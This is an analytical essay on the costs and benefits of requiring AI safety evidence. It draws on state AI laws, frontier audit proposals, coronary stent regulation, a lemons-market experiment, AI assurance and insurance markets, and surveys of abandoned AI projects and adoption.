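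Krishnan's example is Facebook's legal department, which has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5 percent. He says it strains the business far more than that share suggests, though he allows that the harm it prevents may justify the strain. He also suspects that more compliance work would put off the young researchers whom labs compete to hire. One reader replied that the strong researchers they knew mostly wanted AI built with some care, and that many had moved to Anthropic.

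Krishnan doesn't measure the slowdown at Facebook, and Alexander's 1 percent already includes something for delay. They disagree about whether ten times the testing budget is enough. If reviews slowed all of a lab's research by 2 percent, the lab would lose about a week in a year, which is more than the three to six days that Alexander's whole 2 percent converts to. A 10 percent slowdown would set it back five weeks. So Krishnan would be right about the arithmetic even if the friction were too slight for most people at the lab to notice.

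The present laws probably do not cause that much friction. Having to publish a framework, and a report with each release, does not affect most daily research decisions. Krishnan himself writes that most current proposals "don't seem to yet cause that effect", meaning the effect of turning America into "the Brussels of AI". He also regards much safety work as ordinary engineering that a lab needs to do to make a usable product, so that work would not count as a regulatory burden.

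In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to examine the whole of an AI company, including its training processes, allocation of computing power and governance records, and to interview staff. They warn that some of an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks as systems change, so they propose continuous automated monitoring, with new reviews after major releases or serious incidents.

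Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. The next level, their near-term goal for the leading companies, requires more access to confidential information and relies less on what the company tells the auditor. The top two are not yet feasible. They also say the supply of auditors has to grow quickly, so a lab might have to wait for a qualified one. Illinois requires a narrower audit, a yearly check of compliance with its law, and this need not delay any particular release.

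### A week with the model

Calendar time is easier to observe than friction. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that outside evaluators had one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 before its release, and one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one to three weeks, evaluators can often find only obvious vulnerabilities, and they usually lack time to design new methods, build software suited to the model, or repeat a test that went wrong. The EU's code asks developers to give evaluators at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

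Four weeks is several times longer than the three to six days in Alexander's estimate, although evaluators can work while other staff prepare the launch. But if engineers keep changing the model until the last moment, the version evaluators tested may differ considerably from the one customers get. The lab then has to choose between finishing the model sooner and releasing it with evidence about an earlier version.

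Internal testing can take months. The Future Society assumed that its five extra evaluators would need more than five months for a model trained with 10^26 operations. It counted their salaries as a cost to the developer but did not account for any delay. If a lab did all that work between the end of training and the release, the five months would matter far more than the €644,042 cost.

The one-week windows suggest that labs fit outside testing to the release date. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* lists easier-to-meet release deadlines as one advantage of short access. This supports Alexander on the cost of current practice, but the tests are quick partly because they establish little. A regulator who wanted stronger evidence would have to ask for more time. Labs can also postpone a launch without explaining why, so outsiders cannot count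 how many releases testing has delayed.

### Do the demands accumulate?

Krishnan also objects that regulation tends to grow once the apparatus for it exists. He points to finance after the 2008 crisis and aviation after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The state laws give him some support. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, would have required annual outside audits and incident reports within 72 hours. California left both requirements out of SB 53. New York then adopted the 72-hour deadline, and Illinois has already enacted the audits, which Alexander had assigned to the "next generation" of demands.

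The states have brought back some of the dropped duties but made it much cheaper to break them. SB 1047 would have fined developers up to 10 percent of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. On a $10 billion training run, the first fine could have reached $1 billion. The New York bill that Rinehart criticised set fines at 5 to 15 percent of computing cost, but the final law replaced these with fixed sums. A $3 million fine is at most 0.6 percent of a large developer's annual revenue.

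### Rules for the organisations that use AI

Alexander thinks that rules for the schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI models could do real damage. He says his 2 percent figure, which applies to the companies that train the models, does not cover such rules. His example is the Colorado AI Act of 2024. As he describes it, an organisation that used AI to make decisions about people would have had to assess every year whether the system might discriminate, and to notify everyone affected and let them appeal.

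Alexander writes that such a law puts "a constant miasma of fear and bureaucracy over small businesses and nonprofits". Some might never adopt AI, and some start-ups might fail early. A lead in compute would not make up for that, because fewer people would use the resulting models.

Alexander does not count the Colorado act against AI safety, since he classes discrimination as "AI ethics". But in the engineering sense of safety, a check on whether a hiring tool wrongly rejects older applicants is also safety evidence. His claim that the cost is too small to matter therefore applies only to a handful of labs, and he concedes much of the opposing case for the far larger number of organisations that use their models.

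The cost to users is harder to add up because each of them has to pay it. In 2024, for example, Colorado officials budgeted nothing for state agencies to comply with the state's AI act, because most state systems followed rules that people had written. Suppliers then built generative AI into ordinary office software, and the state's technology office had to catalogue the products and assess their risks. Agencies disagreed about which systems the act covered, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25B-004 Fiscal Note* (2025).

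The courts concluded that the law covered the software that gives people on probation a risk score. They asked for seven full-time staff for that one system, and legislators gave them half a post. Assuming an employee costs $150,000 a year, seven would cost about $1 million, and 24 such systems would use up Alexander's $25 million. At half a post each, it would take 333 systems. Neither staffing figure measures the work required, since a department has reason to ask for a lot and a budget committee has reason to grant little. But Colorado has thousands of employers, lenders and landlords, so even at half a post per system, the total could exceed what the labs spend on testing.

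### Colorado's second attempt

The 2024 act never took effect. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, and on 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which applies from 1 January 2027. Technology companies had warned that the 2024 act would lead firms to avoid doing business in Colorado, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, but the act's repeal means that this warning can't be tested.

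ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that Colorado's new law drops the annual impact assessments and the general duty of care. The law covers technology that materially influences decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans, insurance and health care. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), developers must give their customers documents describing the system's intended uses, training data and known limitations. An organisation that uses the system must tell people about it. If the decision goes against someone, the organisation has 30 days to explain the system's role, and the person can ask for a human to reconsider. Developers and organisations that use the system must keep records for at least three years.

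Most of what remains is therefore not evidence of safety. Human review can correct a bad decision, but it does not show in advance that the system is reliable. The documents and records still count as assurance, and they cost much less than a yearly assessment would have.

Colorado's law still covers organisations of any size, including nonprofits, whereas California's rules on automated decisions exempt most businesses with revenue under about $28 million (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Offenders in Colorado face fines of up to $20,000 per violation, but until 2030 the attorney general must first give them 60 days to fix the problem if it can be fixed.

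Much depends on rules that the attorney general was still drafting in October 2026. The draft would presume that a system influenced a decision whenever a reviewer saw its output and the outcome agreed with it. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects for the US Chamber of Commerce that the presumption would apply even when the reviewer reached the same conclusion independently. An organisation would then have less reason to pay for careful review. The Chamber is a business lobby that wants a narrower law, but this objection is sound, even though the draft lets organisations rebut the presumption with evidence of independent review.

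Crenshaw also complains that the state has published no quantitative analysis of the rules' cost to businesses, and asks for at least 12 months to comply after the rules become final. The attorney general has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". A lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay enforcement further. In June 2026 LawFuel reported that a court had suspended enforcement of both the old act and the new one until 14 days after it rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI will file that request only once the rules are final. Businesses still have to prepare for January, as Colorado's own agencies did for the repealed act.

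## The case that safety evidence speeds adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor think producing safety evidence takes a lot of time, while Alexander thinks it costs the large labs very little. Both treat it as a constraint on a product, but it can also attract buyers. A hospital that cannot tell a good diagnostic tool from a bad one may buy neither, and credible evidence for the good one could persuade it to buy.

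Economists call this a market for lemons, after the slang for a bad used car. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, built a small one for an experiment. They expected a person deciding alone to earn 16.5 coins on average. A good AI system would earn 27 and a bad one 4.5. If a share *λ* of the systems are bad and nobody can tell which, picking one at random earns

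27(1 − *λ*) + 4.5*λ* = 27 − 22.5*λ*

This falls below 16.5 once *λ* passes 47 percent. From then on, sensible people avoid AI altogether, including the good systems.

Now suppose that every good system carries an accuracy badge, but so do a third of the bad ones. If 60 percent of all systems are bad, two thirds of those with a badge are good, and picking a system with a badge earns 19.5 coins on average. AI stays worth using until 72 percent of systems are bad, so even imperfect evidence can sustain a market.

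Prices can make the problem worse, because buyers who cannot judge quality will pay only what average quality is worth, and that may not cover a good seller's costs. When it doesn't, good sellers leave, average quality falls, and buyers offer even less. A rule requiring every seller to produce evidence could stop this and leave a larger market than before.

Brundage and colleagues expect audits to increase the use of AI because many buyers could rely on one independent assessment instead of each testing the same model. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that strict documentation and outside checks helped aviation to innovate because companies had a clearer idea of what they might be liable for. Neither paper measures the effect.

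### What happened with coronary stents

The best measurements come from coronary stents, small mesh tubes that hold narrowed heart arteries open. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) studies monthly stent sales and prices from 2004 to 2013 at 372 hospitals in the United States and 416 in five European countries.

American regulators required proof that a stent was safe and effective, which usually meant a large randomised trial. European regulators required only evidence of safety and basic performance, which a smaller trial could provide. Among stents with published trials, the median number of patients tested before launch was 1,313 in the United States and 280 in Europe. Grennan and Town estimate that a US trial cost about $1.6 million a month.

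On average, European doctors could choose from 39 stents and American doctors from 11, but a typical hospital used eight in Europe and five in the United States. When a stent reached both markets, Europeans got it 10 months earlier.

Grennan and Town compared two groups of stents sold under the same European rules. One group was still in trials for the American market, and the other never entered those trials. Stents in US trials looked better on average when they went on sale in Europe, but doctors seemed about equally unsure of both groups.

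Over the next two years, use of the stents in US trials rose about 2.7-fold relative to the number of patients who received no stent. Their use also became much less volatile, as one would expect if doctors were learning which ones worked. Use of the other stents rose about 1.6-fold from a much lower base, according to Grennan and Town's estimates, although they describe it as flat. A gap this large between the two increases would arise by chance roughly one time in ten, so the comparison is only suggestive.

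Other checks make the learning explanation more believable. Balloons used to widen arteries faced similar rules in the US and Europe, and Grennan and Town found no delay in the balloons' US launch and no sign of learning after it. Evidence raised use on average, but poor results could sharply reduce a product's sales. Grennan and Town describe a stent called CoStar, which did well in a small early trial but whose European sales collapsed when the full US trial showed that it worked less well than its rivals.

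### How much testing was worth the wait

Grennan and Town then built a model of how doctors choose stents. In the model, doctors dislike uncertainty and revise their opinion of a stent as trial results come in. After *T* months of US-style trials beyond what Europe required, their remaining uncertainty *σ* is given by

1/*σ*² = 10.4 + 18.8 + 1.6*T*

The 10.4 stands for what doctors know before any testing, the 18.8 for what they learn from the European trials, and the 1.6 for what each extra month adds. Uncertainty starts at 0.31, falls to 0.19 after the European trials, and reaches 0.13 after another 18 months. Later months therefore reduce uncertainty less than earlier ones.

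The table shows the model's estimates for patients who had the X-ray examination that comes before a stent. The last column shows how far the chosen stent falls short of expectations on average, in dollars of health benefit. Doctors pick the stent that looks best, and it often looks best because they have overrated it.

| Testing before sale | Patients who get a stent | Average disappointment per stent |
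|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 percent | $1,096 |
| European requirement | 24.0 percent | $560 |
| European requirement plus 6 months | 26.4 percent | $429 |
| European requirement plus 18 months | 29.0 percent | $292 |
| European requirement plus 30 months | 30.3 percent | $221 |

On these figures, the testing Europe already required nearly doubled the use of stents. The top row is the least certain, because both regions required some testing and the model has to extrapolate to a market without any. The figures assume fixed prices and a fixed range of products, and they leave out the wait for trials to finish.

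The wait can outweigh the gain in adoption. Suppose a completely new kind of product could go on sale now and reach 24 percent of patients, or go on sale in 18 months and reach 29 percent. The delayed product would need almost nine years from today to catch up in total patients treated, and few AI products last that long.

Grennan and Town looked for the trial length that maximizes total surplus, which is the benefit to patients plus manufacturers' profits, minus the cost of the trials. Surplus peaked when trials ran 16 to 17 months longer than Europe required, and was then 4 to 6 percent higher than under the European rules. They could not distinguish American policy from this optimum.

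The optimum is that long partly because patients could use older stents while they waited. When Grennan and Town removed every stent introduced before 2004 from the model, the optimum fell to 7 or 8 months. How much people lose by waiting for AI also depends heavily on what they use in the meantime. A hospital with a working diagnostic tool loses less by waiting for a better one than a hospital without one.

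The best amount of extra testing also depends on how much doctors learn from a trial. It would have been a month at most if doctors had learned a fifth as much from each month, or if new stents had varied half as much in quality. It would have been zero if trials had cost five times as much and manufacturers who could not recover the money had stayed out. AI evidence that an update makes obsolete, or that comes from unrepresentative records, is more like a trial from which doctors learn little.

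Monitoring after sale could replace some of the testing before it. Grennan and Town estimate that if doctors could learn as much about stents from ordinary use as from a trial, at no extra cost, longer trials before sale would be unnecessary and total surplus would rise by 15 to 18 percent. But they found almost no learning from ordinary use in their data, because nobody was systematically linking the stents that hospitals implanted to patients' outcomes. Software can record its own use more easily than a stent can, but someone still has to check whether each diagnosis was right.

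### How far the result carries

Stents are one product, and the doctors who implant them are unusually well informed. They are a small group of specialists who follow new trials at several large conferences a year. A school choosing a tutoring program has no such specialist, so it might ignore a good trial or benefit more from a simple certificate.

Both regions also required similar evidence of basic safety. They differed in the evidence they required of how well a stent worked, so the study cannot show what a stricter or looser safety standard would have done. Grennan and Town point out that safety and effectiveness are hard to separate. If a patient needs a second procedure on the same artery, one could call the first stent unsafe or merely ineffective.

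They also take the supply of new stents as given. If longer trials discouraged companies from inventing stents, the model would not count that loss. Researchers studying other medical devices have looked more directly at how regulation affects innovation.

### What people did when they could see which AI was good

The closest thing to a measurement for AI is an experiment by Erlei and colleagues, who recruited 330 people online and gave each 30 decisions, such as whether a patch of skin was cancerous or a hotel review was fake. Participants could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems, of which three, six or nine were bad. Some participants knew nothing about the systems, while others saw an accuracy score that identified two thirds of the bad ones.

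The accuracy score did not lead people to use AI more often, but it helped them choose better systems. They earned about 36 more coins per ten decisions when three of the ten systems were bad, and 24 more when six were. When nine were bad, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

Another 30 people faced nine bad systems and one good one, but saw enough information to identify the good one every time. They handed over 58 percent of their decisions, compared with about a third among people who faced the same odds with less information. Full evidence therefore increased the use of AI, but these participants still made 42 percent of the decisions themselves, even though they could see a system that was right 90 percent of the time. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust may explain this. More evidence would not necessarily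 remove any of these.

When nine systems were bad, people with less information also used AI too much. They would usually have done better alone, and would have used it less if they had understood the odds. Buyers who cannot judge quality do not always hold back, contrary to what the argument assumes. For example, hospitals adopted Epic's first sepsis tool even though it was flawed.

The experiment measured accuracy rather than safety, and a wrong answer cost participants only 10 pence. Sellers could not change their prices or improve their products. Erlei and colleagues review studies of real markets showing that restaurant hygiene grades lead customers to choose cleaner restaurants and that published ratings change which health insurance people choose. But moving customers from one seller to another does not make the market larger.

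### What surveys and sales can show

Nobody appears to have measured whether certification, audits or insurance lead companies to buy more AI. Most of the evidence comes from surveys about trust and from people who sell assurance.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) counted 524 firms selling AI assurance in the UK, which employed about 12,600 people and added £1.01 billion to the economy. The study included a survey of 1,347 business leaders. According to DG Cities' *AI assurance taxonomies*, 86 percent of them expected their organisation to keep using AI, but only 44 percent were comfortable demonstrating that it complied with UK regulations.

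At least 42 percent of them must therefore have expected to carry on without that comfort. Their discomfort may have made them more cautious about where they used AI, but it did not stop them. The survey covered leaders already using AI, so it cannot show how many other firms avoided AI for lack of evidence.

A newer warning from the insurer AXA XL also suggests that adoption is ahead of assurance. Nearly nine in ten organisations use AI in at least one part of their business, and most lack the governance to match (Recamara, 2026, *AI governance isn't keeping pace with AI adoption, AXA XL warns*). The adoption figure counts a marketing team's chatbot the same as a hospital's diagnostic tool, so a lack of safety evidence could still hold back the riskier uses.

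British ministers expect assurance to increase AI adoption. The study projected that the assurance market could reach £6.53 billion by 2035, and the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) raised this to £18.8 billion if the country removes barriers to using AI. Those projections imply growth of about 18 and 30 percent a year. But DSIT calls assurance a "derivative product", meaning firms buy more of it as they use more AI, so the market could grow at either rate without causing any more firms to adopt AI.

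The quality of the assurance is also unclear. The roadmap cites a finding that up to 38 percent of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. None of the existing certificates in AI assurance skills came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body. The government's first steps were to start building a profession of AI assurers, with a code of ethics and a list of required skills, and to set up an £11 million fund for new methods. It left AI product certification out of the plan, so buyers may get better-qualified auditors but no official mark to look for on the product.

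Such a mark might matter to the public. In focus groups for the 2024 study, 35 people discussed how they decide whether to trust a technology, and they looked for shortcuts such as a familiar brand or a certificate. But certification also takes time. The roadmap describes a scheme for computer security products in which certification took six months to a year on average, and many firms opted out because of the cost.

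### Whether insurance draws buyers in

Insurance could help wary buyers even if they never read the safety evidence. The insurer examines the system, and buyers can infer something about the risk from its willingness to pay for failures. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, calls for policies to build an AI insurance market that would act as "an accelerator, not a brake".

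So far, AI insurance is hard to find and hard to sell. *Most carriers are silent on AI* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that brokers face a divided market with no clear standard for what policies cover. *It may take real losses to sell AI insurance* (Snape, 2026) reports that the head of the insurance broker CRC Specialty expects it may take real losses before businesses buy AI cover. Businesses recognise that they are exposed but are not yet eager to pay for insurance.

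Weak demand for AI insurance suggests that many companies are content to use AI uninsured. If lack of insurance were what kept most of them from using AI, we would expect them to buy it readily when a broker offered it. A bank or hospital with more to lose may be less willing to go uninsured, and Munich Re's agreement to cover a bank's house valuation model shows that such customers exist. But the agreement does not show that the bank would have gone without AI if it had been unable to get insurance.

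### Why not leave it to the firms?

If evidence of safety wins customers, a firm has good reason to pay for it voluntarily. In one version of this argument from economics, every seller except the worst ends up publishing its test results. The best seller publishes to stand out. Buyers then assume that any silent seller is no better than the average of the rest, so the next best publishes too, and the process repeats. On this view, a legal requirement adds only the evidence that customers did not think worth paying for.

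The argument works if testing is free and buyers can check the results, but neither is usually true of AI. A seller can publish the tests its product passed and withhold the rest. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) cites a catalogue of 43 questionable research practices that misrepresent what AI systems can do. Testing also costs money. Only about 20 percent of the stents on sale in Europe had a published trial before launch, although manufacturers were free to run more.

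Manufacturers had a reason to limit testing, since much of a trial's benefit went to other people. In Grennan and Town's model, longer trials often cost manufacturers more than they earned back, even when patients gained enough to make the trials worthwhile overall. European patients also benefited from American trials that European rules did not require. If the United States had cut its testing to the European level, total surplus in Europe would have fallen by 6.4 percent. The best amount of extra testing for Europe was 16 or 17 months before accounting for what Europe learned from American trials, and between 6 and 13 months after.

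Buyers of AI have the same problem. If checking a sepsis tool cost $100,000 and saved each hospital using the tool $10,000, no hospital would pay for the check alone, even though the 731 hospitals using Epic's newer model would together save $7.3 million. Each could reasonably wait for another to pay. The dollar figures are invented, but this incentive to wait would help explain why hospitals commonly install such tools unchecked.

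This reply supports only evidence that others can use. The sepsis model can need very different alert settings at different hospitals, so a hospital using another's results would still have much of the work to do. Requiring every hospital to test the tool on its own patients might still prevent harm, but most of the benefit of each test would go to the hospital that paid for it. The reply also doesn't depend on a law, since hospitals could jointly pay for a study.

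Even good safety evidence does little to speed adoption if nobody asks for it. *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, a 2026 paper in favour of independent certification, acknowledges that a certificate may not change behaviour when buyers do not care enough, and that it stays "commercially weak" unless gatekeepers such as purchasing departments take account of it. Microsoft is one such gatekeeper. Its assurance rules help certified suppliers win business from uncertified ones, but this does not show that Microsoft buys more AI as a result.

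## What company surveys show about abandoned AI projects

Before a firm puts an AI application into production, it usually runs a proof of concept, a small trial to find out whether the application is worth having. If safety evidence is as hard to produce as Narayanan and Kapoor think, we would expect some firms to abandon projects after a successful trial because they can't show that the system is safe enough to use.

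S&P Global's *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025) reports that the share of companies abandoning most of their AI initiatives before production rose from 17 percent to 42 percent in a year. The average organisation scrapped 46 percent of its proofs of concept. The report does not break these figures down by cause, so any argument that the need for safety evidence contributed to them has to rely on the survey's other questions.

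### Whom S&P asked, and when

S&P Global surveys mid-level and senior staff, in IT and other departments, at North American and European organisations that invest in AI. The 17 percent comes from 1,001 respondents in November and December 2023, and the 42 percent from 1,006 respondents in October and November 2024. CIO Dive dates the rise from 2024 to 2025, probably because S&P named the later edition "Use Cases 2025". But the 42 percent can't describe 2025, because Johnston (2025) had published it by 13 January of that year in *Generative AI experiences rapid adoption, but with mixed outcomes*.

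Both figures come from a single question, which asked respondents to estimate, to the best of their knowledge, what percentage of AI projects in proof of concept their organisation abandons before production. Sampling error in the later survey is about 3 percentage points, far too little to explain a 25-point rise. But the kind of project respondents had in mind may have changed, since by late 2024 a team could try out a chatbot in an afternoon and count it as a proof of concept.

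The 46 percent is an average across organisations, so it can differ from the share of all trials dropped. If one firm drops both of its trials and another drops 10 of its 98, the average is 55 percent, even though the two firms drop only 12 of their 100 trials.

### More trials, more failures, more use

Over the same year, the share of these organisations with generative AI in production rose from 41 to 60 percent, above the 47 percent they had expected. Abandonment and adoption can rise together if firms run more trials. Suppose a firm used to start 10 trials and drop 2, and now starts 30 and drops 14. Its failure rate has risen from 20 to 47 percent, but it puts 16 systems into use instead of 8.

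S&P Global links the failures to pressure to deliver projects quickly. Consultants from Boston Consulting Group and KPMG told a CIO Dive event that firms should expect failures with a new technology, and that letting employees test their own ideas is useful even when the ideas fail. Consultants who sell advice on AI have an interest in playing down failed projects, but they are right that firms run trials partly to find out what to drop, which saves money if done early. Someone at a manufacturer told S&P's researchers that staff there were "constantly pushing the brakes" on executives' AI plans because they saw no benefit over a free product like ChatGPT.

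### What the named obstacles mean

CIO Dive lists cost, data privacy and security risks as the top obstacles directly after the abandonment figures, but these answers come from a separate question about challenges in adopting generative AI, rather than reasons for abandoning projects. Respondents could choose as many answers as they liked, and could name privacy as a challenge even if their organisation had put every trial into production. Data privacy and security were each chosen by 38 percent, and cost by 37 percent. When S&P asked about AI in general, 29 percent named confidence in accuracy, 29 percent budget limits, 28 percent resistance from staff, 27 percent resistance from customers and 27 percent a shortage of skills.

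The trend also counts against security as the cause. According to S&P Global (2025), the share naming security risks fell by 7 percentage points in the year that abandonment surged, while the share naming cost rose slightly. In S&P Global (2024), the company's chief analyst, Eric Hanselman, names data quality and budget limitations as the leading causes of AI project failure.

Privacy concerns can lead companies to demand evidence of safety. A manager at a large consumer and retail company told S&P that it was funding more due diligence before switching on generative AI than it probably had for anything before, because of the risk of exposing confidential data. That spending is a cost of demonstrating safety. But an Italian electrical manufacturer quoted in *The AI and labor landscape 2026* (De Lima, Johnston and Malin, 2026) keeps AI away from confidential projects because it believes that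 anything it types into ChatGPT becomes ChatGPT's property. Better test results would not persuade it to use AI on those projects, but a different contract or a model running on its own computers might.

Doubts about accuracy can also have two causes. A firm may distrust a tool because it cannot afford to test it properly, or because it tested the tool and found too many mistakes. The cost of evidence explains the distrust only in the first case. In November 2024, someone at a software company told S&P that 30 percent of the code AI wrote was wrong. A firm that drops a project for that reason is responding to the tool's errors, not to the cost of testing it.

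### How much evidence demands could explain

The published shares give a rough upper bound on how much abandonment data privacy could explain. If every organisation naming privacy dropped all its trials, and only for that reason, privacy would account for 38 of the 46 percentage points of abandonment, or 83 percent. If those organisations dropped trials at the average rate, again only because of privacy, the share would be 38 percent.

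Both assumptions are extreme, because firms often continue a project despite an obstacle. S&P Global (2026) gives some idea of how often an obstacle ends a project. Among energy companies and utilities that had trouble getting access to data, 54 percent said the problem had materially affected the timing, scope or performance of AI initiatives, and another 15 percent said it had halted an initiative or led to its failure. The last column of the table applies that 15 percent to the obstacles most closely related to safety evidence.

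| Obstacle | Organisations naming it | Share of abandonment if they dropped every trial over it | Share of abandonment if they dropped trials at the average rate | Organisations that lost a project, if 15 percent of those naming it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data privacy | 38 percent | 83 percent | 38 percent | 6 percent |
| Security risks | 38 percent | 83 percent | 38 percent | 6 percent |
| Confidence in accuracy | 29 percent | 63 percent | 29 percent | 4 percent |

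The report does not give the overlap between these groups. If it were as small as possible, every organisation would have named at least one of the three obstacles, so they could explain all the abandonment. The 15 percent rate implies, more believably, that at most 16 percent of organisations lost a project to any of the three, and a demand for evidence would have caused only some of those losses. But that rate is for a different obstacle, in one industry, a year later.

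It may also be too low for security. In the late-2024 survey, a fifth of respondents said a shortage of cybersecurity skills had caused a project to fail or be cancelled. Another 32 percent said the shortage had delayed a project, changed its scope or reduced its value. This is the closest S&P Global comes to measuring a cause of abandonment. Cybersecurity staff produce evidence when they test a system before launch, but they also build its defences, and the survey does not separate the two.

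### Firms that weigh risk early

S&P Global found that organisations with below-average failure rates were more likely than others to consider compliance and risk when choosing projects, by more than 10 percentage points. One would expect the opposite if demands for evidence were ending many projects. The organisations with lower failure rates were also more likely to check whether the data they needed was available (54 percent against 42).

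The survey fits two explanations. Thinking about risk early may prevent wasted trials, or these organisations may turn down risky ideas before any trial begins. In the second case, the cost of demonstrating safety is still stopping projects, but too early for the survey to count them.

One result does suggest that fear of errors stops projects. Organisations with above-average failure rates were 77 percent more likely to name reputational damage as a concern, 41 percent more likely to name resistance from customers, and 36 percent more likely to name resistance from staff. S&P's explanation is that many of these organisations had not communicated what AI was good for, or had used it in the wrong places. Failed projects could also have caused the worry about reputation.

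### The 2026 edition

The next edition of the survey, with 1,007 respondents, measured outcomes differently. De Lima and colleagues report that 37 percent of the past year's AI initiatives were live and delivering value. According to S&P Global, organisations had terminated another 26 percent, which leaves about 37 percent still in development or only partly deployed.

The new figure of 26 percent can't be compared directly with the earlier 46 percent, because it is a share of all initiatives, including unfinished ones, and seems to count systems that firms switched off after launch. Leaving out the unfinished initiatives, firms terminated 26 out of every 63, or 41 percent, which is close to the earlier figure.

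The unfinished initiatives could matter more here than the terminated ones, since they would include projects waiting for safety evidence, as well as those waiting for usable data. *Agentic AI Use Cases* (Hanselman and Johnston, 2026) reports that many initiatives stay in limited deployment, although organisations think most of their projects deliver value. It also mentions major concerns about data quality, rising costs and a lack of central control.

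Trust in AI has fallen. In 2023, 66 percent of respondents completely or mostly trusted models from outside suppliers, compared with 46 percent in the 2026 edition. Organisations kept investing anyway. In 52 percent of projects, AI offers only insights or recommendations and people make the decisions. Only about a fifth of projects aim for AI that acts without human intervention. A firm that cannot show a system is reliable enough to run alone may therefore still deploy it as an assistant. The firm would lose some of the benefit, but the project would not count as abandoned.

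Energy companies are a useful check because their mistakes can be dangerous. They terminated 34 percent of their initiatives, more than average. But they have adopted AI agents faster than other industries and planned for about a quarter of their projects to be fully autonomous. The technical challenges they named most often were connecting systems and getting good data.

### Why other firms do not use AI

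All of S&P's respondents work for organisations that already invest in AI, but most businesses don't. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share of American businesses using AI at 17 to 20 percent between December 2025 and May 2026. Older figures from the same survey are lower partly because, until November 2025, the bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services" (Federal Reserve, 2026). It now asks about AI used in any business function.

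The survey is much larger than S&P's. About 117,000 businesses answered its latest extra questions on AI (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*). Only about 10 percent of those asked replied, so the answers could still be unrepresentative if firms interested in AI were more or less willing to reply than others.

In the winter of 2023–24, the bureau asked businesses that did not expect to use AI in the next six months why they did not. The table shows the most common answer and the four answers that might reflect a demand for safety evidence. The second column of figures gives more weight to businesses with more employees.

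| Reason for not planning to use AI | Share of businesses | Weighted by employment |
|---|---|---|
| AI is not applicable to the business | 80.9 percent | 76.2 percent |
| Concerns about privacy or security | 6.6 percent | 8.9 percent |
| AI is not mature enough | 6.1 percent | 8.1 percent |
| Concerns about bias | 2.8 percent | 2.6 percent |
| Laws and regulations prevent or restrict it | 1.2 percent | 2.5 percent |

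Here the shares are small enough that adding them gives a useful upper limit. At most 16.7 percent of businesses named privacy or security, immaturity, bias or the law, and probably fewer did, because each business could give several reasons. Weighted by employment, the limit is 22.1 percent. Most of these businesses were presumably not thinking of safety evidence when they answered.

Worries about privacy may have become more common since 2023–24. The North Carolina Department of Commerce reports that, among the state's businesses with no plans to use AI, 63 percent say AI is not applicable to them, about 22 percent cite privacy or security, and only about 7 percent cite cost. One state's answers cannot establish a national trend, but they suggest that the 2023–24 limit may now be too low.

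The bureau's adoption figure, like AXA XL's, includes any business that uses AI for anything, and the bureau asks only businesses with no plans to use AI for their reasons. Bonney and colleagues find that firms using AI most often use it for sales and marketing (52 percent), strategy and business development (45 percent) and IT (41 percent). More than half use it in three functions or fewer. The official figures are therefore good evidence that safety demands do not hold back AI in general, but weak evidence about uses where errors have serious consequences.

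The differences between industries have the same limitation. Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* puts AI use in early May 2026 at 33.9 percent in finance and insurance, 39.7 percent in the information sector and around 14 percent in retail. Banks face far stricter demands for evidence than shops, yet finance and insurance firms use AI at more than twice the rate of retailers. Firm size explains part of this gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 50 to 60 percent of very large firms in information, professional services and finance use AI. Surveys of banks are a better guide to how they treat AI in lending.

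### Gartner's forecasts

A survey by the research firm Gartner (2026) also found investment growing despite poor results. It covered 1,303 people at organisations with annual revenue of at least $50 million, and 85 percent of the functional leaders among them planned to spend more on AI in 2026. About 11 percent of organisations did not know what their function had spent on AI in 2025. A manager who doesn't know what a project cost will struggle to show that it was worth the money, even if the evidence for its safety is good.

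In July 2024, Gartner predicted that firms would abandon at least 30 percent of generative AI projects after proof of concept by the end of 2025, because of poor data, inadequate risk controls, rising costs or unclear business value. S&P's survey a few months later found an average abandonment rate of 46 percent. In its 2026 edition, the rate was 26 percent of all initiatives, or 41 percent of finished ones. Both S&P surveys covered every kind of AI, so they are not directly comparable with Gartner's forecast, but they suggest it was roughly right and possibly too low.

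In June 2025 Gartner predicted that firms would cancel more than 40 percent of projects involving AI agents by the end of 2027, for much the same reasons. It is too early to check this prediction. Inadequate risk controls are the only reason Gartner gave that resembles a lack of safety evidence, and Gartner did not estimate how many projects would be canceled because of them.

### Software as a comparison

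Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in research reported by MIT Sloan, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. This suggests that the need for safety evidence isn't the main thing holding AI back, because most software faces few safety rules and developers can usually release a new version of an app without asking a regulator.

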